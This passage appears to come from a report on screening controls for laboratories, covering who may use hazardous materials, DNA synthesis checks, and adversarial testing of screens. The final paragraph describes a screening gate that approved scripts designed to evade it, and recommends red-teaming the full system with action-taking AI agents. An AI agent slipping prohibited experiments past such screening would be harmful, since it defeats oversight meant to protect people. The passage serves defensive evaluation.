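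Neither list records what the material is for. Many dangerous substances have legitimate uses in medicine or research, so when a material matches, a person often needs to ask who is requesting it and why. Turner therefore recommends controls on who may use the laboratory and records of who authorised each experiment.

The four conditions apply here as well. The list has to cover the hazard, the bottle has to contain what its label says, and no order may bypass the check. The last of these needs particular care in a laboratory that makes its own DNA, because a supplier's screening doesn't cover sequences made in-house. In such a laboratory, the check has to control the synthesiser too.

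Screening also has to work against people who are trying to evade it, whereas most equipment limits only have to catch mistakes. The trapped-ion gate did well on ordinary scripts but approved some that the team had designed to get past it. Turner therefore wants evaluators to test the complete system, using agents that can take actions as well as write text, to find out whether the screening catches prohibited experiments before they run. Testing a screen only on ordinary orders shows how often it interrupts legitimate work, but not how well it resists deliberate evasion.
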